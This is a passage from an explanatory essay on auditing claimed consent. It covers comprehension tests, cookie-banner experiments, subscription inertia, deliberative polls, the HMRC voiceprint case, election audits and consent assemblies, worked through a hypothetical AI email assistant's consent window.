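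The correction here is small, but it depends on knowing how often people pass without understanding.

| Chance of passing without understanding | Share who understand, if 60% pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% |

An easy question can therefore make a badly informed group look well informed. If one of five answers is sensible and the other four are silly, people who never opened the terms will pick the sensible one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy. A company could estimate how often uninformed people pass by giving the question to people who haven't seen the offer, since any who pass must be guessing or relying on what they already knew. It could estimate how often informed people pass by interviewing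 a few dozen people at length and then giving the question to those who clearly understood.

Even when the average is correct, some people end up in the wrong group. In the example, about one in seven of those who pass don't understand, and about the same share of those who fail do understand. If the company asks two questions about the same fact, worded differently enough for guesses to be independent, fewer than one in twenty-five of the people who pass both will have done so by guessing.

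About a quarter of people in clinical trials apparently didn't know that they could have said no, even though researchers have to explain the studies and patients have strong reasons to listen. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies and found that about 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and about 75% that taking part was voluntary.

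Each of these percentages covers one fact, but consent usually depends on several. If 75% of people know each of five facts, the share who know all five could be anywhere from zero to 75%. It would be about 24% if knowing one fact were unrelated to knowing the others. A later review, *The reality of informed consent*, concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to. Patients had particular trouble understanding risks, side effects and the idea that chance would decide who got a placebo.

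The main bias in such checks comes from whoever writes the questions. A company can ask about the benefits of email access, which it has advertised for a month, but not about the training. Timing also matters, because a patient questioned six months after an operation may have understood the risks on the day and forgotten them since.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that 52.2% of participants thought closing a cookie pop-up without choosing would reject cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. This result is hard to interpret. Many people may hold a false belief, or they may have been guessing, which would make about half of them wrong if they had only two answers to choose from. In either case, they didn't know what closing the pop-up would do, so a website can't treat it as consent.

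### Asking again later

A company can ask the same people again a few weeks later, using a fair question. Suppose that half of all users want the email feature and that they accept at the rates assumed earlier, with 10% of unwilling users saying yes to the fair window and 90% to the window with the big button. If everyone answers the second question accurately, about 10% of those who accepted in the fair window will say no, compared with about 48% of those who accepted in the big-button window. Changes of mind should affect both groups about equally, so the difference comes mostly from which window they saw originally.

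The company shouldn't tell people what they said the first time, because Wu's annotators often defended choices they hadn't made. If someone who hasn't seen the log says she refused, the company also learns that the log may be wrong.

When some people don't reply, the result can only be given as a range, as in the South Coast check. If the company writes to 1,000 users who accepted, and 350 say yes, 150 say no and 500 don't reply, then between 35% and 85% still agree.

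Companies often cite the share of customers who cancel. A low cancellation rate looks like repeated approval, since customers could have left in any month. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) tests this with records from a large payment card network. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old number stops working, and the subscriptions charged to it lapse that month unless she chooses to keep them by entering the new number.

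Cancellations rose steeply in those months. Harford (2023) reports in *Netflix and bill* that, in an earlier version of the research covering ten popular services, about 2% of subscribers cancelled in a typical month and at least 8% did when a card was replaced. Einav and colleagues estimate that, on average, inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue compared with what the same subscribers would have paid without it.

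Banks replace cards for reasons that have little to do with whether someone likes Netflix, so a card replacement is close to an experiment. For every hundred subscribers whose cards were replaced, at least six more left than would have in an ordinary month. The fact that they hadn't cancelled the month before was very weak evidence that they wanted the service.

Active renewal can undercount people who want the service, because entering a sixteen-digit card number is a nuisance and some of those who left may just not have got round to it. A one-tap question would separate them from people who no longer cared. Cancellations show that continued payment is poor evidence of continuing agreement, but the original yes may still have been genuine, since someone who cancels in her third year may have been delighted in her first.

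Asking again also fails to catch users whose minds the company has permanently changed. A user persuaded by a month of remarks about email access will say yes in March and again in June.

### Comparing users with people who were never exposed

To measure that kind of influence, the company needs to compare users who heard the remarks with users who didn't. It could turn the remarks off for a random group of users for the whole month and then ask everyone the same neutral question. If 70% of those who heard the remarks say yes and 40% of those who didn't hear them say yes, the remarks produced 30 percentage points of the approval.

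This doesn't show that the extra approval is invalid, since people may have learned something true and useful from the remarks. The company could give a third group one accurate explanation of the feature, including the training. If 55% of these users accept, that is 15 points lower than the rate among users who saw the remarks, and the company should have to explain the difference.

The cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues includes a comparison group of this kind, but only for the design of a single screen. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that replaced websites' own pop-ups and carried out their choices wherever technically possible. On pop-ups that didn't steer people, 65% accepted all cookies on assigned sites, and 61% did so during a week of ordinary browsing. Moving the refusal option behind another click cut rejections by 17.8% on the assigned sites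 and 9.4% in ordinary browsing. Colours and button order made little difference. When the design varied from site to site, 68.9% of participants made different choices on different sites, compared with 30.8% when it stayed the same.

A majority accepted cookies without any steering, which supports the companies' claim that many people don't mind. But the participants had agreed to let researchers track their browsing, so they were probably more relaxed about tracking than most people. They had also been clicking on cookie pop-ups for years before the experiment, and an unsteered screen couldn't remove the habits they had learned.

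The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. After the four weeks, they also used Facebook less than the others and put a lower monetary value on it. How much people valued Facebook therefore depended partly on whether they had used it recently.

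The value participants placed on Facebook didn't collapse, which suggests that most of their attachment wasn't just momentary habit. But four weeks away can't undo ten years of use. The experiment also included only people who would leave for a moderate payment, so it excluded those who depended on Facebook most, for whom the question of independence matters most.

Finding unexposed people gets harder as a system spreads. If nearly everyone in a country uses an AI assistant, the few who don't will differ from the rest in age, income or attitude, and they will still hear the assistant's opinions from their friends, so the best time to set aside a comparison group is before launch.

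### Deliberative polls

Many people have no opinion on a proposal because they have never had a reason to think about it. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, designed the deliberative poll to find out what they would think if they thought about it. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to meet for a weekend. Participants get briefing papers that people on opposing sides have checked, discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the original questions again, in private.

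Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held polls like this with their customers. On average, the share of participants who would pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. An ordinary survey would have shown a public about evenly split, even though most respondents had probably never considered where their electricity came from.

The main bias comes from whoever writes the briefing papers and chooses the experts, since a small change in emphasis can affect a whole weekend of discussion. If our email company held a deliberative poll with its own papers and its own engineers as the experts, it would be giving a long sales presentation. Having opponents check the material helps, provided they can insist on changes.

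Another problem is that people who give up a weekend to discuss electricity are more patient and more interested in public affairs than those who decline, even if the original sample was random. Organisers can compare the two groups' first answers, but that won't show whether those who declined would have been as easy to persuade. People also find it easier to endorse paying a little more when they are among conscientious people than when they get the bill.

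If the 84% was nonetheless exactly right about what informed Texans would want, a regulator choosing power stations for the whole state could reasonably give it more weight than the 52%. A similar figure would be much less useful to the email company, which needs each user's own permission. Even if a few hundred people spent a weekend learning about the feature and approved of it, a user who wasn't there still wouldn't know about the training.

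## Carrying out an audit of claimed consent

Before the email company relies on its 92%, an outside auditor could contact some of the people behind that figure and check whether they agreed to what the company is doing. She would work in this order:

1. Have the company state the permission it claims. Here, it claims that everyone who clicked "Accept" let the assistant read her email to answer her questions, and let the company train future models on it.
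2. Record who designed the window, how many other versions they tried, what they stood to gain, and what the assistant had told users beforehand.
3. Fix the pass marks.
4. Draw a random sample of the recorded yeses.
5. Test each channel condition.
6. Report the result as a range.
7. Decide what the company may still do.

The auditor sets the pass marks before drawing the sample because people who have seen a result tend to justify a standard that suits it. When asked what they accepted, some users will say "something to do with my email". If the auditor hasn't already decided whether that answer counts, the company will argue that it does.

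She also needs a pass mark for the whole batch. For example, the company might have to ask everyone again if fewer than 95% of the sampled yeses are valid. The number is a matter of judgement, but it should be higher for training a model, which is hard to undo, than for a search feature that users can switch off. Passing would only mean that asking everybody again isn't worth the trouble, as long as people can easily withdraw. The company still wouldn't have permission from the people whose yeses weren't valid.

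### Testing a thousand yeses

Suppose that a million users saw the window, 920,000 accepted, and the auditor samples 1,000 of those.

| Check | People who pass | Share of those who reached this check | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yes traces to a person entitled to give it | 980 | 98% | 98% |
| She can say what she accepted, including the training | 588 | 60% | 59% |
| She says yes again on a neutral screen | 441 | 75% | 44% |

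The margin of chance error on the last figure is

1.96 × √(0.441 × 0.559 / 1000) ≈ 0.03

so between 41% and 47% of all the recorded yeses would probably survive the same checks. Since only 92% of users accepted in the first place, the company has a yes that holds up from about 41% of the people it asked.

The auditor has to ask people what they accepted before she shows them the neutral screen, because that screen explains the training. For the same reason, she asks what they clicked before she shows them the log.

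None of these checks tests independence. To test it, the auditor needs a comparison group of users who never heard the assistant's remarks. If the company didn't keep one, she should say that she couldn't test this condition.

Following the same people through all three checks shows how many yeses pass all of them, whereas three separate samples would show only the pass rate for each check. Suppose that 98% of the first sample trace to an entitled person, 60% of the second can say what they accepted, and 75% of the third repeat their yes. Multiplying these gives 44% again, but that is correct only if passing one check is unrelated to passing the others. If the failures overlap as little as possible, only 33% of the yeses pass all three (100 − 2 − 40 − 25). If they overlap as much as possible, 60% do. Some overlap is likely, because people who first learn about the training from the neutral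 screen may be less willing to say yes again than people who already knew about it.

### Errors in the tests

The question about training will misclassify some people. At the rates assumed earlier, 90% of people who understand pass, and so do 20% of people who don't. The 588 passes then consist of 504 people who understood and 84 who guessed. Another 56 people understood but failed.

Answers on the neutral screen can also be wrong. If 95% of willing people and 10% of unwilling people accept on it, a 75% acceptance rate means that about 76% are willing, so the errors almost cancel out. Applying that share to all 560 people who understood gives 428 willing people, or 43% of the sample.

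The two kinds of error don't cancel out for individuals. If they are unrelated, about 75 of the 441 passed by a guess or a slip, and about 60 people who should have passed did not. The auditor can therefore be more confident in her percentage than in her list of names.

The corrected percentage also depends on the error rates the auditor assumes. If 40% of uninformed people can pass the question by guessing, rather than 20%, only 392 people understood, and the corrected figure falls from 43% to 30%. This difference is much larger than the 3-point margin, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it. An auditor who doesn't know which guessing rate is right should report a range of at least 30% to 43%, before allowing for chance.

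### What the other 56% have said

Of the 559 people whose consent the audit couldn't verify, 20 couldn't be matched to anyone entitled to decide, 392 couldn't say what they had accepted, and 147 said no on the neutral screen. Only the 147 have refused, and some of them may have validly agreed at first and since changed their minds. Many of the 392 might be happy to agree once told about the training. For the other 412, the company has neither a refusal nor a permission it can show, so it would be wrong to announce that 56% of users object.

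Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had to deal with millions of consents of this kind. In January 2017 it began asking callers to its helplines to repeat a phrase so that their voice could serve as a password. After a complaint by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, found that callers had no clear way to decline and didn't know they could (*Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner*).

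HMRC held about seven million voiceprints and tried to contact the people they belonged to. According to DWF's *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019), a summary by a law firm, about 1.25 million replied, of whom about 20% refused. That means roughly 1 million people agreed, 250,000 refused and 5.75 million did not reply. Without assumptions about those who did not reply, the share of the seven million who were willing could be anywhere from 14% to 96%.

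The regulator didn't have to decide where in that range the truth lay. It found that HMRC had broken the law by keeping the voiceprints of people who hadn't replied and of some who had refused, and ordered HMRC and its suppliers to delete every voiceprint for which HMRC lacked explicit consent. In *HMRC's Voice ID system and GDPR*, HMRC's chief executive, Thompson (2019), wrote that it would keep the records of about 1.5 million people who had given explicit consent since October 2018, and delete those of about 5 million who hadn't called or used the service since then to reconfirm their consent. He also called the service popular, and he may have been right, since four in five of those who replied agreed to it, but he still deleted the records of those who hadn't reconfirmed.

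### How an audit can go wrong

The wording of the auditor's question can sway people, as the original window did. "Please confirm that you are happy with your current settings" encourages people to say yes, while "Did you know that the company reads your private messages?" is likely to alarm them. One safeguard is to have the company write one version and a critic write another, and give each to a random half of the sample. If 80% of people repeat their yes on the company's version and 70% on the critic's, the surviving shares are 47% and 41% respectively, and the auditor reports both. Splitting the sample makes each result less precise, because each half contains only 500 of the sampled yeses and so has a margin of error of more than 4 points. The two sides may also write questions so slanted that the range is useless, in which case someone neutral has to edit them.

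A company that controls the records can cheat more directly. It could remove people who complained before handing over the log, choose the sample itself, or remind users about the training the week before the audit. To prevent some of this, the auditor can require the company to publish a digital fingerprint of the log before she draws her sample. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it will almost certainly stop matching if anyone alters an entry. She can then choose the entries with dice rolled in public. The fingerprint won't reveal entries that were wrong from the start, so the company should also send users a receipt when it makes each entry, stating what it recorded. The auditor can ask people in the sample for their receipts and compare them with the log.

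These safeguards reduce privacy. The auditor has to see names and contact details, which users never agreed to share with her, and a receipt lets other people check what someone chose. This hardly matters for an email feature, but an employee whose manager wants her to accept might prefer that nobody could prove what she chose.

Missing replies are probably the most common problem. In the worked case all 980 people answered. If 490 of them had never replied and about 220 of the others had passed every check, the share of all 980 who would pass could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. The air-quality agency in Los Angeles had the same difficulty with its five replies.

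The auditor can narrow this range by choosing 100 of the silent people at random and trying much harder to reach them, with phone calls, letters and payment for their time, which must be the same whatever they answer. If 90 of them eventually answer and 30 pass, then between 30% and 40% of the silent group would pass. Adding them to the 220 gives a total of 37% to 42%, with a further chance error of about 4 or 5 points either way. This is expensive, and it pesters people who may have ignored the first message because they wanted the company to leave them alone.

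Finally, a company that knows the test can prepare its users for it. If it learns that the auditor will ask "What do we do with your messages besides answering your questions?", it can add a cheerful line to the window saying that messages "help us improve". Users will remember the phrase and pass without realising that it means training a model. To prevent this, an auditor can keep a large stock of questions, pick some at random, and publish those only after use. But a company can reasonably object to a standard it wasn't allowed to see, and outsiders can't repeat a secret test. As a compromise, the auditor can publish what users need to understand and keep only the wording of the questions secret.

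### Checking a thousand websites

The ICO's checks on cookie banners are an example of a large audit, although they tested websites and not the people visiting them. In January 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that it would bring Britain's 1,000 most popular websites into compliance. It had already assessed the top 200 and sent its concerns to 134 of them. It checked whether a site stored advertising cookies before visitors could choose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site stored them without consent.

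The ICO (2025) reported that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed by December. Of these, 415 had passed without intervention. The other 564 changed their practices after the regulator wrote to them or, where letters didn't work, opened an investigation. It issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases. The rise from 415 to 979 suggests that sites will fix their banners when a regulator checks the banners and can punish the sites.

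The ICO specified that the sites had passed "at the time of testing", and it plans to retest them in case they return to their old practices. When the project began, Mondaq's *UK ICO announces cookies compliance review of the UK's top 1000 websites* noted that the regulator hadn't said which sites were on its list. Withholding the list probably made more sites behave as if they might be on it, but it also stopped outsiders from checking the same sites.

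A later study appears to contradict the regulator, but both results could be correct. ALT Agency, a marketing agency in Birmingham, tested 200 well-known British sites in 2026 and said that 120 of them set tracking cookies before visitors had consented, according to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*. The agency chose different sites and counted analytics cookies as well as marketing ones, while the ICO's checks concerned advertising cookies. The agency may also have a commercial interest in finding faults, so its figure is a better reason to check again than to conclude that the ICO was wrong.

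In an earlier round of checks, the ICO wrote to 53 of the 100 most popular sites, and 52 made changes. Slaughter and May's *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech* reports that most altered their banners, while some switched to contextual advertising, which is based on the page rather than the visitor, or began asking visitors to accept tracking or pay. Contextual advertising reduces a site's need for consent to tracking, but charging visitors who refuse is a new reason to doubt that those who accept have validly consented.

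All three of the ICO's checks concern what a website does, so a site could pass them even if most visitors believed that clicking "Reject" would lock them out. Our company would do well on similar checks if it gave its window two equal buttons and obeyed every refusal. But if the clause about training stayed behind the link, 392 of the 980 people would still miss it.

### Checking an election

Election officials have better methods than companies for showing that they counted the yeses correctly. Every way of counting votes, including counting by hand, can go wrong through error or deliberate manipulation, so *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) recommends creating a reliable paper record and then auditing it. Verified Voting's *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* adds that voters need a chance to check their paper ballots, and that officials must be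 able to account for where the ballots have been.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or they count every ballot by hand. Suppose a candidate reportedly beat her only opponent by 60% to 40%. If the race was really a tie, each ballot drawn would have a 50% chance of being hers. Each ballot for her therefore multiplies the evidence by 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, and each ballot for her opponent multiplies it by 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. If officials stop only when the product reaches 20, the chance that they confirm a wrong result is at most 1 in 20. When the reported count is accurate, this takes about 150 ballots on average, even if millions of people voted.

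An audit is only as reliable as the records it checks. *Auditing Elections*, a set of teaching notes, calls an audit "security theater" if the paper trail is untrustworthy or voters had no chance to check the record. The same applies to an audit of a consent log that users have never seen, however carefully the auditor samples it.

Even a perfect election audit doesn't test whether people voted freely. The 99.7% result in Austria's 1938 plebiscite could have been an accurate count of the ballots. If so, officials checking a random sample would have confirmed it almost at once, without learning about the slits in the voting booths or the arrests.

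An election auditor can't follow the same people from one check to the next. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that voters should be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to, because otherwise somebody could buy their votes or threaten them. This limits the evidence an election can produce. A consent auditor can go back to the person who clicked, because the company needs to know whose permission it has. But that person doesn't have the protection of secrecy, and where people have reason to fear whoever is asking, following up may only lead more of them to say yes out of fear.

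### After a failed audit

With only 44% of its yeses valid, the company fails by any plausible standard. About 400,000 of its 920,000 yeses are probably valid, but the auditor has tested only 1,000, so the company doesn't know which to keep and which to discard.

It can ask everyone again and give them a fair amount of time to reply. If it gets the same response rate as HMRC, only about 165,000 people will answer, and many who wanted the feature will lose it because they didn't open a message. Asking people the next time they use the assistant would reach more of them. HMRC eventually did something similar, getting explicit consent from callers when they rang. Six years later, in July 2025, it changed how it asks for consent to suit a new enrolment process, according to its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* (2018).

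The company could also narrow the permission it claims. Suppose that 340 of the 392 people who didn't know about the training did know that the assistant would read their messages to answer questions, and that 255 of those 340 agree again when asked about this use alone. With the 441 who accepted both uses, that makes 696 people, or 70% of the sample, and some of the 147 who refused might also agree to the smaller request. The company should stop the training immediately, but it would have a much better basis for leaving the feature on while it asks again, even though some people still haven't agreed.

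Some uses have to be reversed. The company can disconnect inboxes and delete its copies of messages, but it may not be able to remove their influence from a model already trained on them. The order against HMRC covered suppliers too, because deleting the company's own copy achieves little if its contractors keep theirs. Someone then has to check that the data was deleted, and ICAS's *HMRC’s worrying GDPR breach* reports that the ICO planned a follow-up audit. The ICO didn't fine HMRC. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Calls Out HMRC for Illegal Biometric Data Collection*, the ICO thought the breach was unlikely to cause damage or distress, and took into account that HMRC had tried to get proper consent afterwards.

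The last option is to justify the use on grounds other than consent. European data protection law allows several, such as carrying out a contract or meeting a legal duty. They aren't always available. For example, the ICO held that only consent could have covered HMRC's voiceprints. A company that changes its grounds also has to stop saying that its users agreed.

In *Disconsents* (2026), the American law professors Levinson and Pozen argue that the same few responses to failed consent recur throughout the law. The most common is to define consent down, lowering the standard until what people did counts as consent. Our company would be doing this if it decided after the audit that knowing "something to do with my email" was enough. Levinson and Pozen explain that courts and officials tolerate this because even poor consent is some evidence of what people want, and because a high standard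 could leave too many ordinary contracts open to challenge. American criminal courts as they now exist couldn't function if judges rejected every guilty plea made under pressure.

A second response is to replace consent with legal rules about what is allowed. Levinson and Pozen think the case for keeping consent is weakest where people value it mainly as a means to an end that it regularly fails to achieve. They give data privacy as an example, and contrast it with sex, where consent is part of what makes the act acceptable at all. This seems right for cookies but less clearly so for an inbox, because many people would mind a stranger reading their mail even if it did no harm. Levinson and Pozen acknowledge that such rules would override the choices of people who are glad to exchange their data for free services.

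Lawmakers can instead strengthen the rules that protect consent, as the GDPR does. Levinson and Pozen doubt that this is enough, because more information doesn't help much when one side has most of the power. They prefer a fourth response, changing the conditions in which people are asked, for example by making markets more competitive or by helping weaker parties to bargain together. This involves what they call a consent–consent tradeoff, in which a group may gain a more meaningful choice only by restricting some of its members' choices. For example, a trade union that can require fees from every worker gets better terms for all of them, but overrides those who would rather not pay.

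### Asking an assembly

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose a collective arrangement of this kind for personal data. A company or regulator would ask a "consent assembly" to permit some use of data. The assembly would be a randomly selected group that matches the population in characteristics such as age and income, and perhaps in attitudes to privacy. Similar assemblies on public policy typically have 30 to 200 members. As in a deliberative poll, the members would hear from the company and from independent experts and discuss what they heard. They would then accept the request, reject it, or accept it with conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

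In one case that Kyi and colleagues imagine, several platforms want to sell users' uploaded images to a start-up that trains AI models. The platforms can't trace everyone who appears in the pictures, and the users agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such models existed. The assembly refuses. Because the case is invented, its outcome isn't evidence of what a real assembly would decide, and Kyi and colleagues say the idea still needs testing.

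Members of an assembly would understand the question well, and a lack of understanding caused most of the failures in the email audit. An assembly could also represent people who never see a consent window, such as the user's sister, whose letters are in the inbox. But Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may try to steer assemblies, as they steer users through the design of screens. Their remedy is a neutral organiser, such as a regulator or a privacy group, and they cite research suggesting that assemblies are hard to manipulate through framing. Even so, much depends on who chooses the experts, and on a subject like AI training the company may be the only party that knows the details. A privacy group isn't neutral either, since it may want the assembly to refuse as much as the company wants it to agree.

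Repeated requests are a less obvious risk. After a rejection, the company may revise its proposal and take it to an assembly of new members. Suppose that 70% of well-informed people would support a proposal that needs 75%. An assembly of 100 would still reach 75% about 16% of the time by chance, and at least one of five assemblies would do so about 59% of the time. The organiser could require a long wait between requests, but this would delay improved proposals as well as unchanged ones. Alternatively, it could tell each new assembly how the earlier ones voted, but members might then copy the earlier majority.

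A decision by 100 people also isn't permission from the million who weren't there. Kyi and colleagues concede that their scheme reduces individual choice, and suggest letting people opt out. They also describe a more modest version, in which assemblies recommend defaults that each person can accept or change. For the email company, an assembly could decide what the window should say and whether the company may ask for training rights at all, but each user would still have to decide whether to grant those rights for her own inbox.
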